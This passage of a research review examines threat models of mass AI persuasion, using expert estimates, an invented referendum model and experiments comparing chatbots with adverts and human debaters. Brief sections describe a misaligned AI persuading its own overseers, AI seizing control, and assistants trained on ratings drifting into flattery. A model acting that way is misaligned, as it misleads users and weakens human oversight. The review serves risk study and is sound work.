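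Users' own preferences can make the problem worse. Barnes warned that training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites supporting evidence from a more recent study of conversations that could move users towards beliefs at odds with reality or actions at odds with their own values. Users rated these conversations more highly than those with an ordinary helpful assistant. A company that trained its next model on such ratings would reward this behaviour even if every employee disapproved of it.

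Influence can also be sold. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that recommends a restaurant because the restaurant pays for mentions. The same partner could ask a user what they thought of a political debate and then gently cast doubt on one candidate. If a campaign pays for that, the influence is intended, and the case becomes a version of the tilted assistant. The taxonomy used in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, separates unintended from intended influence by listing overreliance and loss of human agency apart from deliberate propaganda.

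The effect of commercial drift on a whole society is less clear. Burtell and Woodside predict that if machines held most of the persuasive power, human beliefs would become highly correlated with those of the machines, or of the few people who run them. Flattery should have the opposite effect, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes conservatives and progressives further apart. Both could happen at once on different questions. Users might come to share a model's mistakes on subjects they know little about while growing more certain of their existing political opinions. Sharing mistakes would remove the independence that a majority needs to be reliable, and growing more certain would make people less willing to accept correction from one another.

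*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, however, reports that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they think it less biased than a human source. Preliminary findings suggest that this can reduce hostility towards people who hold those views. Whether an assistant deepens or narrows divisions could therefore depend on whether companies train it to please its users or to challenge them.

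### A misaligned AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including their overseers' judgements. The harm would be a loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

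### Persuasion as part of a larger crisis

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, treats persuasion as one harm among several. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the model consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI causes several distinct kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.
- INTERACTION: these harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
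- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Disinformation matters here mainly because it weakens the response to other harms. If disinformation alone would do 10 units of harm and a wave of cyberattacks 20, the INTERACTION claim implies that both at once would do far more than 30. Citizens might ignore official warnings about the attacks because they no longer believed officials. Bales thinks false beliefs and distrust could leave people in separate bubbles, unable to agree on what was going wrong as technology changed the world around them. Other harms would weaken society at the same time. Unemployment could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, and the rich could buy protection from problems that only they had the power to solve.

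Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated, with false information helping to stop people organising against it. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until no human was in control. Or AI systems could seize control more easily because a weakened society would be slow to recognise the danger and agree on a response.

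Bales starts from fairly conservative assumptions: many countries and companies still hold power, change is slow enough for humans to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. This makes the model useful to people who doubt that there will be a sudden takeover. But Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, and deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as detecting disinformation. Interactions can also reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms. The model therefore shows how moderately effective persuasion could contribute to disaster but gives no basis for estimating how often it would.

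### How large the early authors thought the risk was

Barnes roughly estimated that the threat from AI persuasion was a tenth as large as the threat from standard alignment failure. Someone who put the risk of catastrophic alignment failure at 10% would therefore put the separate risk from persuasion at about 1%. The two also overlap, and Barnes suggested that about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure might include persuasion on the scale of a whole society. Barnes still considered the threat from persuasion large enough to justify work on any reasonably practical remedy.

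Barnes also estimated the chance that three kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes assumed a dedicated effort of around $100 million on top of general progress in AI.

| Capability | What it would do | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | After a conversation with an AI that they knew might lie, people would have about an even chance of trusting it above all other sources for the next few days | 15% |
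| Companion | Over some months, about half of users would form a bond with it, and it would influence their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | It would be so reliable on things people could check that about half would feel inclined to trust it over their friends on things they could not | 30% |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". One argument for them was that persuasion is easy to practise. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats, and people could report what they believed after each one. The arguments against them were that humans have probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers, and that few people change their political loyalties. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. What people say straight after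 a chat also doesn't reliably predict what they will believe or do later.

Chatbots have improved greatly since 2021, and they now change opinions more than expert debaters do in text conversations. Barnes defines highly competent persuasion by whom people trust days later, so changing opinions in one conversation does not meet the definition. The assistant Barnes describes is closer to products that already exist. The definition requires only that people find it useful and come back, not that it have unusual power over their minds.

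Burtell and Woodside argued that persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control, but gave no probability. They warned of serious damage to public discourse if unregulated systems became, for instance, more persuasive than 99% of humans. They also listed reasons why this might not happen. A chatbot has no body or first-hand experience to help it win trust, and many people are wary of new technology and the companies behind it. But an AI system never tires, and it can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work.

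### The six premises

The models tell different stories, but a threat model of mass AI persuasion needs some version of the following argument:

1. Strength: AI messages change what people believe or do by enough to matter.
2. Direction: the changes push the same way often enough that they do not cancel out.
3. Reach: a large enough share of the population meets the messages and attends to them.
4. Persistence: the changes last until they affect decisions, or the AI keeps renewing them.
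5. Weak resistance: audiences, rivals and institutions fail to block or reverse the changes.
6. Collective effect: the changes that remain damage society's ability to inspect, contest and correct its beliefs.

Therefore, AI persuasion causes a loss of collective epistemic control.

The first four premises establish only a lasting change in many people's opinions, which an honest vaccination campaign also aims for. Weak resistance and collective effect turn this change into a loss of control. These two premises are harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign societies to have working courts and newspapers the way they can assign people to chatbots.

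Refuting any one premise outright would defeat the argument, but the premises are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A weak message may be enough if it reaches everyone every day, and a short-lived effect may be enough if people come back to the system before it fades. Barnes notes that a system could achieve lasting influence just by becoming the adviser people return to. Each premise also has to hold because of AI, since otherwise AI adds nothing to the threat.

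The models do not depend on the six premises equally:

| Threat model | Strength | Direction | Reach | Persistence | Weak resistance | Collective effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside campaign | Moderate | High | High | Moderate | High | High |
| 2. Tilted assistant | Low | High | High | Low | High | High |
| 3. Persuasion race | High | Moderate | High | High | High | High |
| 4. Commercial drift | Low | Moderate | High | Low | High | High |
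| 5. Misaligned AI | High | High | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Bales's polycrisis | Low | Low | High | Moderate | High | High |

An outside campaign needs to be only moderately persuasive, because an apparent majority can partly substitute for a good argument. But it depends heavily on reach, since its operators have to show their messages to people who didn't ask for them. In a persuasion race, the messages need to reinforce one another within each group, but they can cancel out across the country. Commercial drift needs a common tendency, such as flattery, but not a common opinion. A misaligned AI would need to reach only people in powerful positions, so a survey of the general public could miss the problem. In Bales's model, contradictory messages could do as much damage as consistent ones if they left people unable to agree on anything.

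The tilted assistant and commercial drift models do not depend on AI being more persuasive than an ordinary person. The copied source in the jury calculation, for instance, needed no special power to persuade. People choose their assistant, consult it often and expect it to help, so a small influence can recur hundreds of times without meeting the suspicion that a campaign advertisement would. Evidence that people check what assistants tell them, or divide their questions among several assistants with different owners and different faults, would seriously weaken both models.

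A persuasion race depends on AI that can hold people to an ideology better than parents, preachers and propagandists already do. Evidence that AI has no such advantage, or that its effects soon fade, would count heavily against that model. The uneventful 2024 elections are most relevant to outside campaigns. They are much less informative about tilted assistants, because an owner who made an assistant slightly favour one side would not have caused the flood of fake news that observers were looking for.

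## Building scenarios and putting numbers on them

A rating of "high" for reach could mean that an AI campaign reaches a hundred thousand voters or ten million, so numerical estimates are easier to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for turning a threat model into an estimate, such as the probability that AI causes more than a given amount of damage in a year. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, not for the harm that would follow. US aviation rules do limit harm, requiring that failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

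Murray and colleagues define risk as the product of three quantities: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm results. They developed their method on cyberattacks, but an invented referendum can show how it would apply to an election. A country with 10 million voters is about to vote on raising the minimum wage, and a foreign government wants the proposal to fail. It pays a local front group to buy adverts that invite voters to talk to a chatbot. The chatbot argues openly for a no vote but does not reveal who is paying.

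### The six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks by actor, target and type of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example. They keep those with precedents, drop implausible ones such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks, and favour those where AI would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often or let them do something new. This method would probably keep the front group scenario, because governments used front groups long before AI. It might drop the scenario of a company slanting its own assistant, which has fewer precedents. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards familiar attacks and think it may be justified for forecasts of the next 12 months. That justification is weaker for slow changes in how a society forms its beliefs.

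Step 2 is to break the scenario into parameters that someone can estimate: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success. Small parts are easier to estimate than large ones. But experts may imagine a different route for each part, so that the combined figure describes no event that could actually happen. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out stages that the attacker could do without. The referendum needs only a few parameters:

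| Parameter | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Foreign governments that try | 1 |
| Campaigns before the vote | 1 |
| Chance that nobody exposes the front group before the adverts run | 80% |
| Chance that the advertising platform leaves the adverts up | 50% |
| Voters shifted if both happen | 10,500 |

The table has no row for finding a chatbot willing to argue, because this is rarely an obstacle. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told seven models to persuade people about immigration or the minimum wage, and recorded one refusal in thousands of conversations. The last row differs in kind from the two above it. Unlike an attempt to break into a computer network, which either works or does not, a persuasion campaign succeeds with some voters and fails with others, so the number of voters shifted needs a separate calculation.

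The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk if the actor had no AI. Murray and colleagues estimate it from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. In the referendum example, the foreign government could have bought ordinary video adverts through the same front group. If the adverts would have shifted 6,000 voters, the chatbot's uplift is at most 4,500 voters, not 10,500.

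Step 4 is to choose indicators, meaning measurements of an AI system that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because developers can run them cheaply on every new model. Murray and colleagues require that researchers accept the benchmark, that its tasks resemble the scenario, and that the best models still score well below the maximum.

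Persuasion has no equally convenient indicator, since general ability predicts it poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions and additional training raised persuasiveness more than model size did. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, even though it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. In that experiment, GPT-5 raised support for its side by about 20 percentage points when told simply to persuade, but by only 11 when told to rely on information.

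The most direct indicator of a model's persuasiveness is an experiment that measures opinion change in people. Such experiments take longer than a benchmark, and their results may apply only to models that companies have since replaced. Counting a model's manipulative tactics is not a reliable substitute. Google DeepMind's trials found "no clean mapping" between how often a model used such tactics and how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*.

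In step 5, experts connect the indicator to the parameters. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model is to succeed at this stage. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and draw a curve through the answers. For the referendum, experts might estimate how many voters would change their vote after using a chatbot that moves opinion by 5, 10 or 20 points in a survey experiment.

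Persuasiveness need not rise in a straight line with model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models of very different sizes and found that further increases in size brought ever smaller gains in persuasiveness (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*). Extending a straight line from the small models' results would have overestimated how persuasive the large models were.

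The last step combines the estimates. Chances multiply when every stage has to succeed, so the campaign in the table has a 40% chance of running (0.8 × 0.5). It shifts 4,200 voters on average (0.4 × 10,500), though there is a 60% chance that it shifts nobody. Ordinary adverts placed by the same group would shift 2,400 on average (0.4 × 6,000), so the average uplift is 1,800. If the government had a second, independent front group with the same 40% chance, the chance that at least one campaign ran would be 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

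Experts give ranges rather than single values, so Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each parameter from the experts' ranges, calculates the result and repeats this many times. If AI added more than 20,000 switched votes in 5% of the runs, the estimated chance of that outcome would be 5%.

### What is harder than with cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Because there is little data on losses traceable to AI, they validated it with expert reviews and by checking whether different sets of estimates agreed. They expect the method to work for harmful manipulation too, since it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and, in their view, measurable harm. But they make no such claim for diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time. The method therefore fits a single campaign in one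 referendum reasonably well, but may not fit a gradual loss of collective epistemic control at all.

Researchers can express the harm from a cyberattack in dollars, but they have no agreed unit for the harm from persuasion. They could measure switched votes, changed results or damage to a society's ability to correct itself, and they may rank the same campaigns differently depending on which they choose. If 10,500 people switch from yes to no, the margin shifts by 21,000 votes, which would reverse the result of a very close referendum but not of most others. A smaller campaign might switch no votes and still do more lasting damage by destroying trust in the electoral commission.

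Persuasion, unlike ransomware, is also often legitimate, and Chen, Kalla and Le call it "a legitimate and central feature of democratic discourse". A trade union could run an honest chatbot that argued for the higher minimum wage and moved 10,500 voters towards yes. A count of switched votes would be the same for the union as for the foreign campaign. To count only the harmful part, an analyst has to decide what made the foreign campaign wrong. All 10,500 votes might count as harm if the problem was the hidden sponsor, but only the votes changed by false claims would count if the problem was those claims.

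Predictions about elections are harder to check as well. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears in yearly figures, the model needs review, but nobody publishes yearly figures for wrongly persuaded voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared outside those experiments. This is evidence against any model that predicts that large shifts have already happened, but little evidence against one that predicts small shifts. A shift of 10,500 among 10 million voters is about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

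Two simplifications in the method matter more for elections than for cybercrime. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it. If the foreign chatbot worked, other campaigns would copy it, including some on the opposing side, so more attempts could mean a smaller net effect. The method also probably underestimates risk where rare disasters, such as a society losing the ability to correct its beliefs, account for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such disasters separately.

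### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A voter must first receive a message, which means encountering it and paying attention to it, and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

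Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). They measured acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total. The first was about whether "illegal immigrants" should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge state residents. Some participants talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued in favor. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described talented students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. A control group watched a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and each effect was about 5 points five weeks later.

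The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Chen and colleagues again found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

To estimate the cost of reaching one person through conversation, the researchers ran adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, ran others that offered $1 for doing so, and priced conversations with paid participants on the survey site Prolific. For ordinary campaigning, they used the price of YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip, which consultants put at about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election. They then divided the cost of reaching one person by the share of people who would still hold the new opinion about a month later.

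| Method | Cost per person reached | People reached for each one persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | 2,000 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 20 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 20 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 20 | $74 |

Chatbots look cheaper than adverts, but the comparison depends heavily on an assumption about how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would remain when it ran on YouTube. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, because field studies often find almost no effect from campaigning and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, and they acknowledge that this could overstate it, since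 people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta.

At the median answer of 14%, an advert would persuade 0.7% of its viewers and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots' effects also shrank to 14% of their measured size, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The $48 to $74 figures are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

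The results on scale are more informative. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached them all would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. Conventional adverts could reach 42 million people in a month and gain about 21,000 votes even at the 1% rate, or about 294,000 at the median rate.

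Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them. Models have since improved, and Chen, Kalla and Le found that later ones moved support on the immigration question by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. If that advantage lasted, the cost per voter for chatbots would fall by about a third, whereas replacing the lowest expert estimate with the median cuts the cost of adverts by more than nine-tenths.

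Better models also do not make people interested in politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still see relatively little political news even when AI is widely used. This low exposure limits campaigns that have to attract an audience more than it limits the owner of a popular assistant.

### People shifted in an electorate of 10 million

The same reasoning gives a formula for the size of a campaign's effect:

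people shifted = population × share reached × share persuaded × share that lasts

The share reached corresponds to Zaller's reception step, and the share persuaded corresponds to his acceptance step. Of the six premises, the formula covers reach, strength and persistence but leaves out direction, resistance and collective effect.

Suppose the minimum-wage referendum faces two threats. The front group's chatbot argues openly for a no vote, while the owner of a popular assistant secretly slants its answers the same way. The shares of people persuaded come from a field experiment that Kalla (2026) reports in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and the shares reached are invented. The calculation ignores decay, so the share that lasts is 100%.

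| | Open conversation | Hidden slant |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share reached (invented) | 0.5% | 40% |
| People reached | 50,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Share persuaded | 21% | 1% |
| People shifted | 10,500 | 40,000 |

The hidden slant is 21 times weaker per person but shifts almost four times as many people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* explains why reach often decides such comparisons. Widely seen content may reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

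This ranking is fragile, however, because it depends on an effect of one percentage point, which is small and hard to measure. If the true effect is zero, the hidden slant shifts nobody, and the open conversations become the larger threat, shifting 10,500 people. The two threats are equal when the slant persuades about 0.26% of users. A defender choosing between monitoring adverts and auditing assistants would need to know whether the true effect is above or below that figure.

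The invented reach figures matter just as much. Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). With a reach of 8%, the hidden slant shifts 8,000 people, fewer than the open conversations do. The surveys also count users of every AI product, while the owner of one assistant can slant only that assistant.

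Getting 0.5% of voters into open conversations would take considerable effort. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for a conversation, about 0.9% of the people who saw the advert wrote at least two messages. At that rate, the front group would have to show its advert to about 5.7 million of the 10 million voters to get 50,000 conversations.

The formula also has to account for who can be persuaded. Kalla's hidden chatbot argued against the view each participant already held, whereas a slanted assistant would push everyone towards no. If half of its 4 million users already intended to vote no, only the other 2 million could switch, and the total would fall from 40,000 to 20,000. Economists often allow for this with a "persuasion rate", the share of people who change their behaviour, counting only those who received the message and weren't already going to do what it urged.

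Researchers can also work backwards from a change in public behaviour to the persuasion rate, but the answer depends on the reach they assume. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, estimates how such rhetoric affects donations. The persuasion rate was 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone who could have been exposed, but about 9.45% if it reached only a tenth of them. An investigator who knew that an AI assistant had shifted 40,000 votes would face the same problem, because persuading 1% of 4 million users or 10% of 400,000 would produce the same total.

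### Stories, games and expert estimates

Many of these numbers are missing when a government or company first considers a threat, so analysts often begin with a narrative scenario. They can start from a first event, such as a foreign government hiring a contractor, and follow the different ways it could unfold. Engineers call this event tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, they start from the disaster and work out what would have to cause it. An analyst who worked backwards from a wrongly decided vote in the referendum story would soon have to explain why the yes campaign did not expose the front group.

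Writing out a scenario can reveal a missing step or a threat nobody had considered, but it can't establish how likely the threat is. A good story can mislead readers about this, because added detail makes it more vivid but less probable. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has only a 33% chance.

Tabletop games test how people respond to a scenario. Officials, journalists and platform staff might play themselves in a game set three days before a referendum, when the organiser announces that a chatbot with an unknown sponsor has talked to 50,000 voters. The players may discover that the electoral commission has no power to demand the advertiser's name, or that the platform and the commission each expect the other to warn the public. These weaknesses exist whether or not such a campaign ever happens. But the game cannot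 measure how many voters the chatbot would persuade, because the organiser decides that in advance. Players may also be more alert than they would be in an ordinary week, because they know they are in an exercise.

Expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' estimates, can supply numbers where data is lacking. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, each expert revises privately, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. Answering alone at first keeps a confident speaker from influencing the others' first estimates, and asking for a range discourages false precision. A single risk model can require up to a month of part-time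 work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field.

To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. This agreement is some evidence that the estimates are accurate, but it is limited because five characters played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. Murray and colleagues also accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

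Asking experts for their judgements is a good way to find out where they disagree. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that eight experts disagreed widely about which scenarios were riskiest, largely because they disagreed about how well persuasion works. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would survive outside an experiment. The estimates differed by a factor of 60, implying a cost of anything from less than $2 to $100 per persuaded voter. Averaging them would give a single cost but wouldn't show which expert was right. To find out, researchers would have to show the adverts to some randomly chosen voters during a real campaign and compare their opinions with those of voters who had not seen them.

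## Whether AI persuades better than people and existing media

Most researchers test the first premise, strength, by comparing AI with something a campaign could already use, such as a volunteer, a trained canvasser or an advert. The comparison helps establish AI's uplift, meaning how much it adds to existing methods. If a government could get the same shift in opinion from hired canvassers, a persuasive chatbot would mainly save it money.

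The results have changed as the models have changed. In studies up to early 2025, AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. By 2026, AI was beating champion debaters in typed conversations, although researchers still disagree about how far that result applies outside the experiments.

### Parity in the early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 direct comparisons between language models and human communicators, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the language models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a question where opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, that interval would run from a human lead of about 1.4 points to an AI lead of about 2.8.

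The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. When the researchers analyzed model, topic and format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in conversations than in single messages. But this analysis used only 12 results, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold up.

Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message rather than a conversation. Nearly half of the participants came from one 2025 study, which compared Claude with campaign videos and also produced the cost estimates for chatbots and adverts. Hölbling and colleagues' finding of parity is therefore good evidence about older models but weak evidence about newer ones that can respond to objections.

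### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved UK adults 6.1 points towards its position, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 9 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a generic one, but that study was smaller and could have missed a three-point difference.

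The researchers then varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
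| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive when all the models had the same chat training. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both probably much larger. The likely reason is post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The study tested two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

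Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training designed for persuasion. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. They report that this raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a Llama model of this size and run it on a laptop, so a propagandist could get the persuasive power of a leading 2024 model without getting past any company's safeguards.

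A simpler method, training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, made their claims more accurate but barely changed how persuasive the models were.

Personalisation had little effect, adding no more than one point in any version. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. The small effect counts against the fear that AI will persuade mainly by exploiting personal profiles, at least within a single political conversation. An AI companion that had known someone for a year would have far more personal information to use.

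### Why dense information persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that psychologists developed for human persuaders did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and shares their own.

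The factual instruction seems to work by getting models to make more checkable claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with others. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Among commercial models, the number of claims accounted for about three-quarters of the differences in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

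There are several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim could add a little to the case, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but whether the chatbot is manipulating people depends on which is correct. Someone who changes their mind after weighing 25 true claims has been rationally persuaded, but the chatbot has bypassed a person's reasoning if they give up on weighing the claims and assume that so many must add up to something.

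The claims also became less accurate as they became more numerous. Overall, 81% were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the factual instruction and 78% under other instructions. The reward model made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, a higher share than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

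False claims were probably a by-product of this approach, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A campaign could therefore use accurate information without becoming much less persuasive. But a campaign that chose its chatbot only for persuasiveness might unintentionally spread falsehoods.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effects of a system that combined the best model, instructions, training and personalisation. It would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with it. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

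### Voters in three national elections

People's opinions on a policy they have rarely considered may be easier to change than their opinions of a presidential candidate. Lin and colleagues, who ran the Massachusetts experiment on Question 4, also tested chatbots on voters in three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to Vargiu and Nai. People who initially opposed that candidate moved more than supporters.

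In 2025 the team repeated the experiment in Canada, with chatbots supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with chatbots supporting Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. As in the United States, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Lin and colleagues found much larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States, with these voters moving about 10 points. Chatbots persuaded people more by discussing policy than by praising a candidate's personality, and supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts.

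Chatbots moved strong opponents of Question 4 in Massachusetts by about 15 points, several times the average effect on support for Harris or Trump in the US presidential race. One likely reason is that most Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates, and many were loyal to a party, whereas few had probably thought much about legalising psychedelics. But chatbots also had large effects in national elections in Canada and Poland.

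### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Vargiu and Nai note that a shift of 2 to 3 points is larger than the average effect of a political advert, but the advert figures come from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen and colleagues object to such comparisons, and they tested chatbots and an advert side by side in their benchmark of seven models.

Their first experiment, in August 2025, tested four models on 12,988 Americans. On tuition fees for "illegal immigrants", a question from the team's earlier study, all four models were more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, raising the share of people in favour by 22 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video.

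On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the video's effect from their earlier study. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants, they put it at about 6 percentage points, compared with nearly 14 for the chatbots. This second comparison is weaker because it again relies on participants from another experiment.

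In the team's 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown no consistent advantage over videos. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have overtaken real campaign adverts. That is true of the formats they tested, but the typical conversation included 614 words from the chatbot, whereas a one-minute video has time for about 150. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the amount they said. A fairer test of skill would compare them with a video or an article of similar length. A campaign manager may not care whether the advantage comes from skill or length, but people are much more likely to sit through a short advert than a long political conversation.

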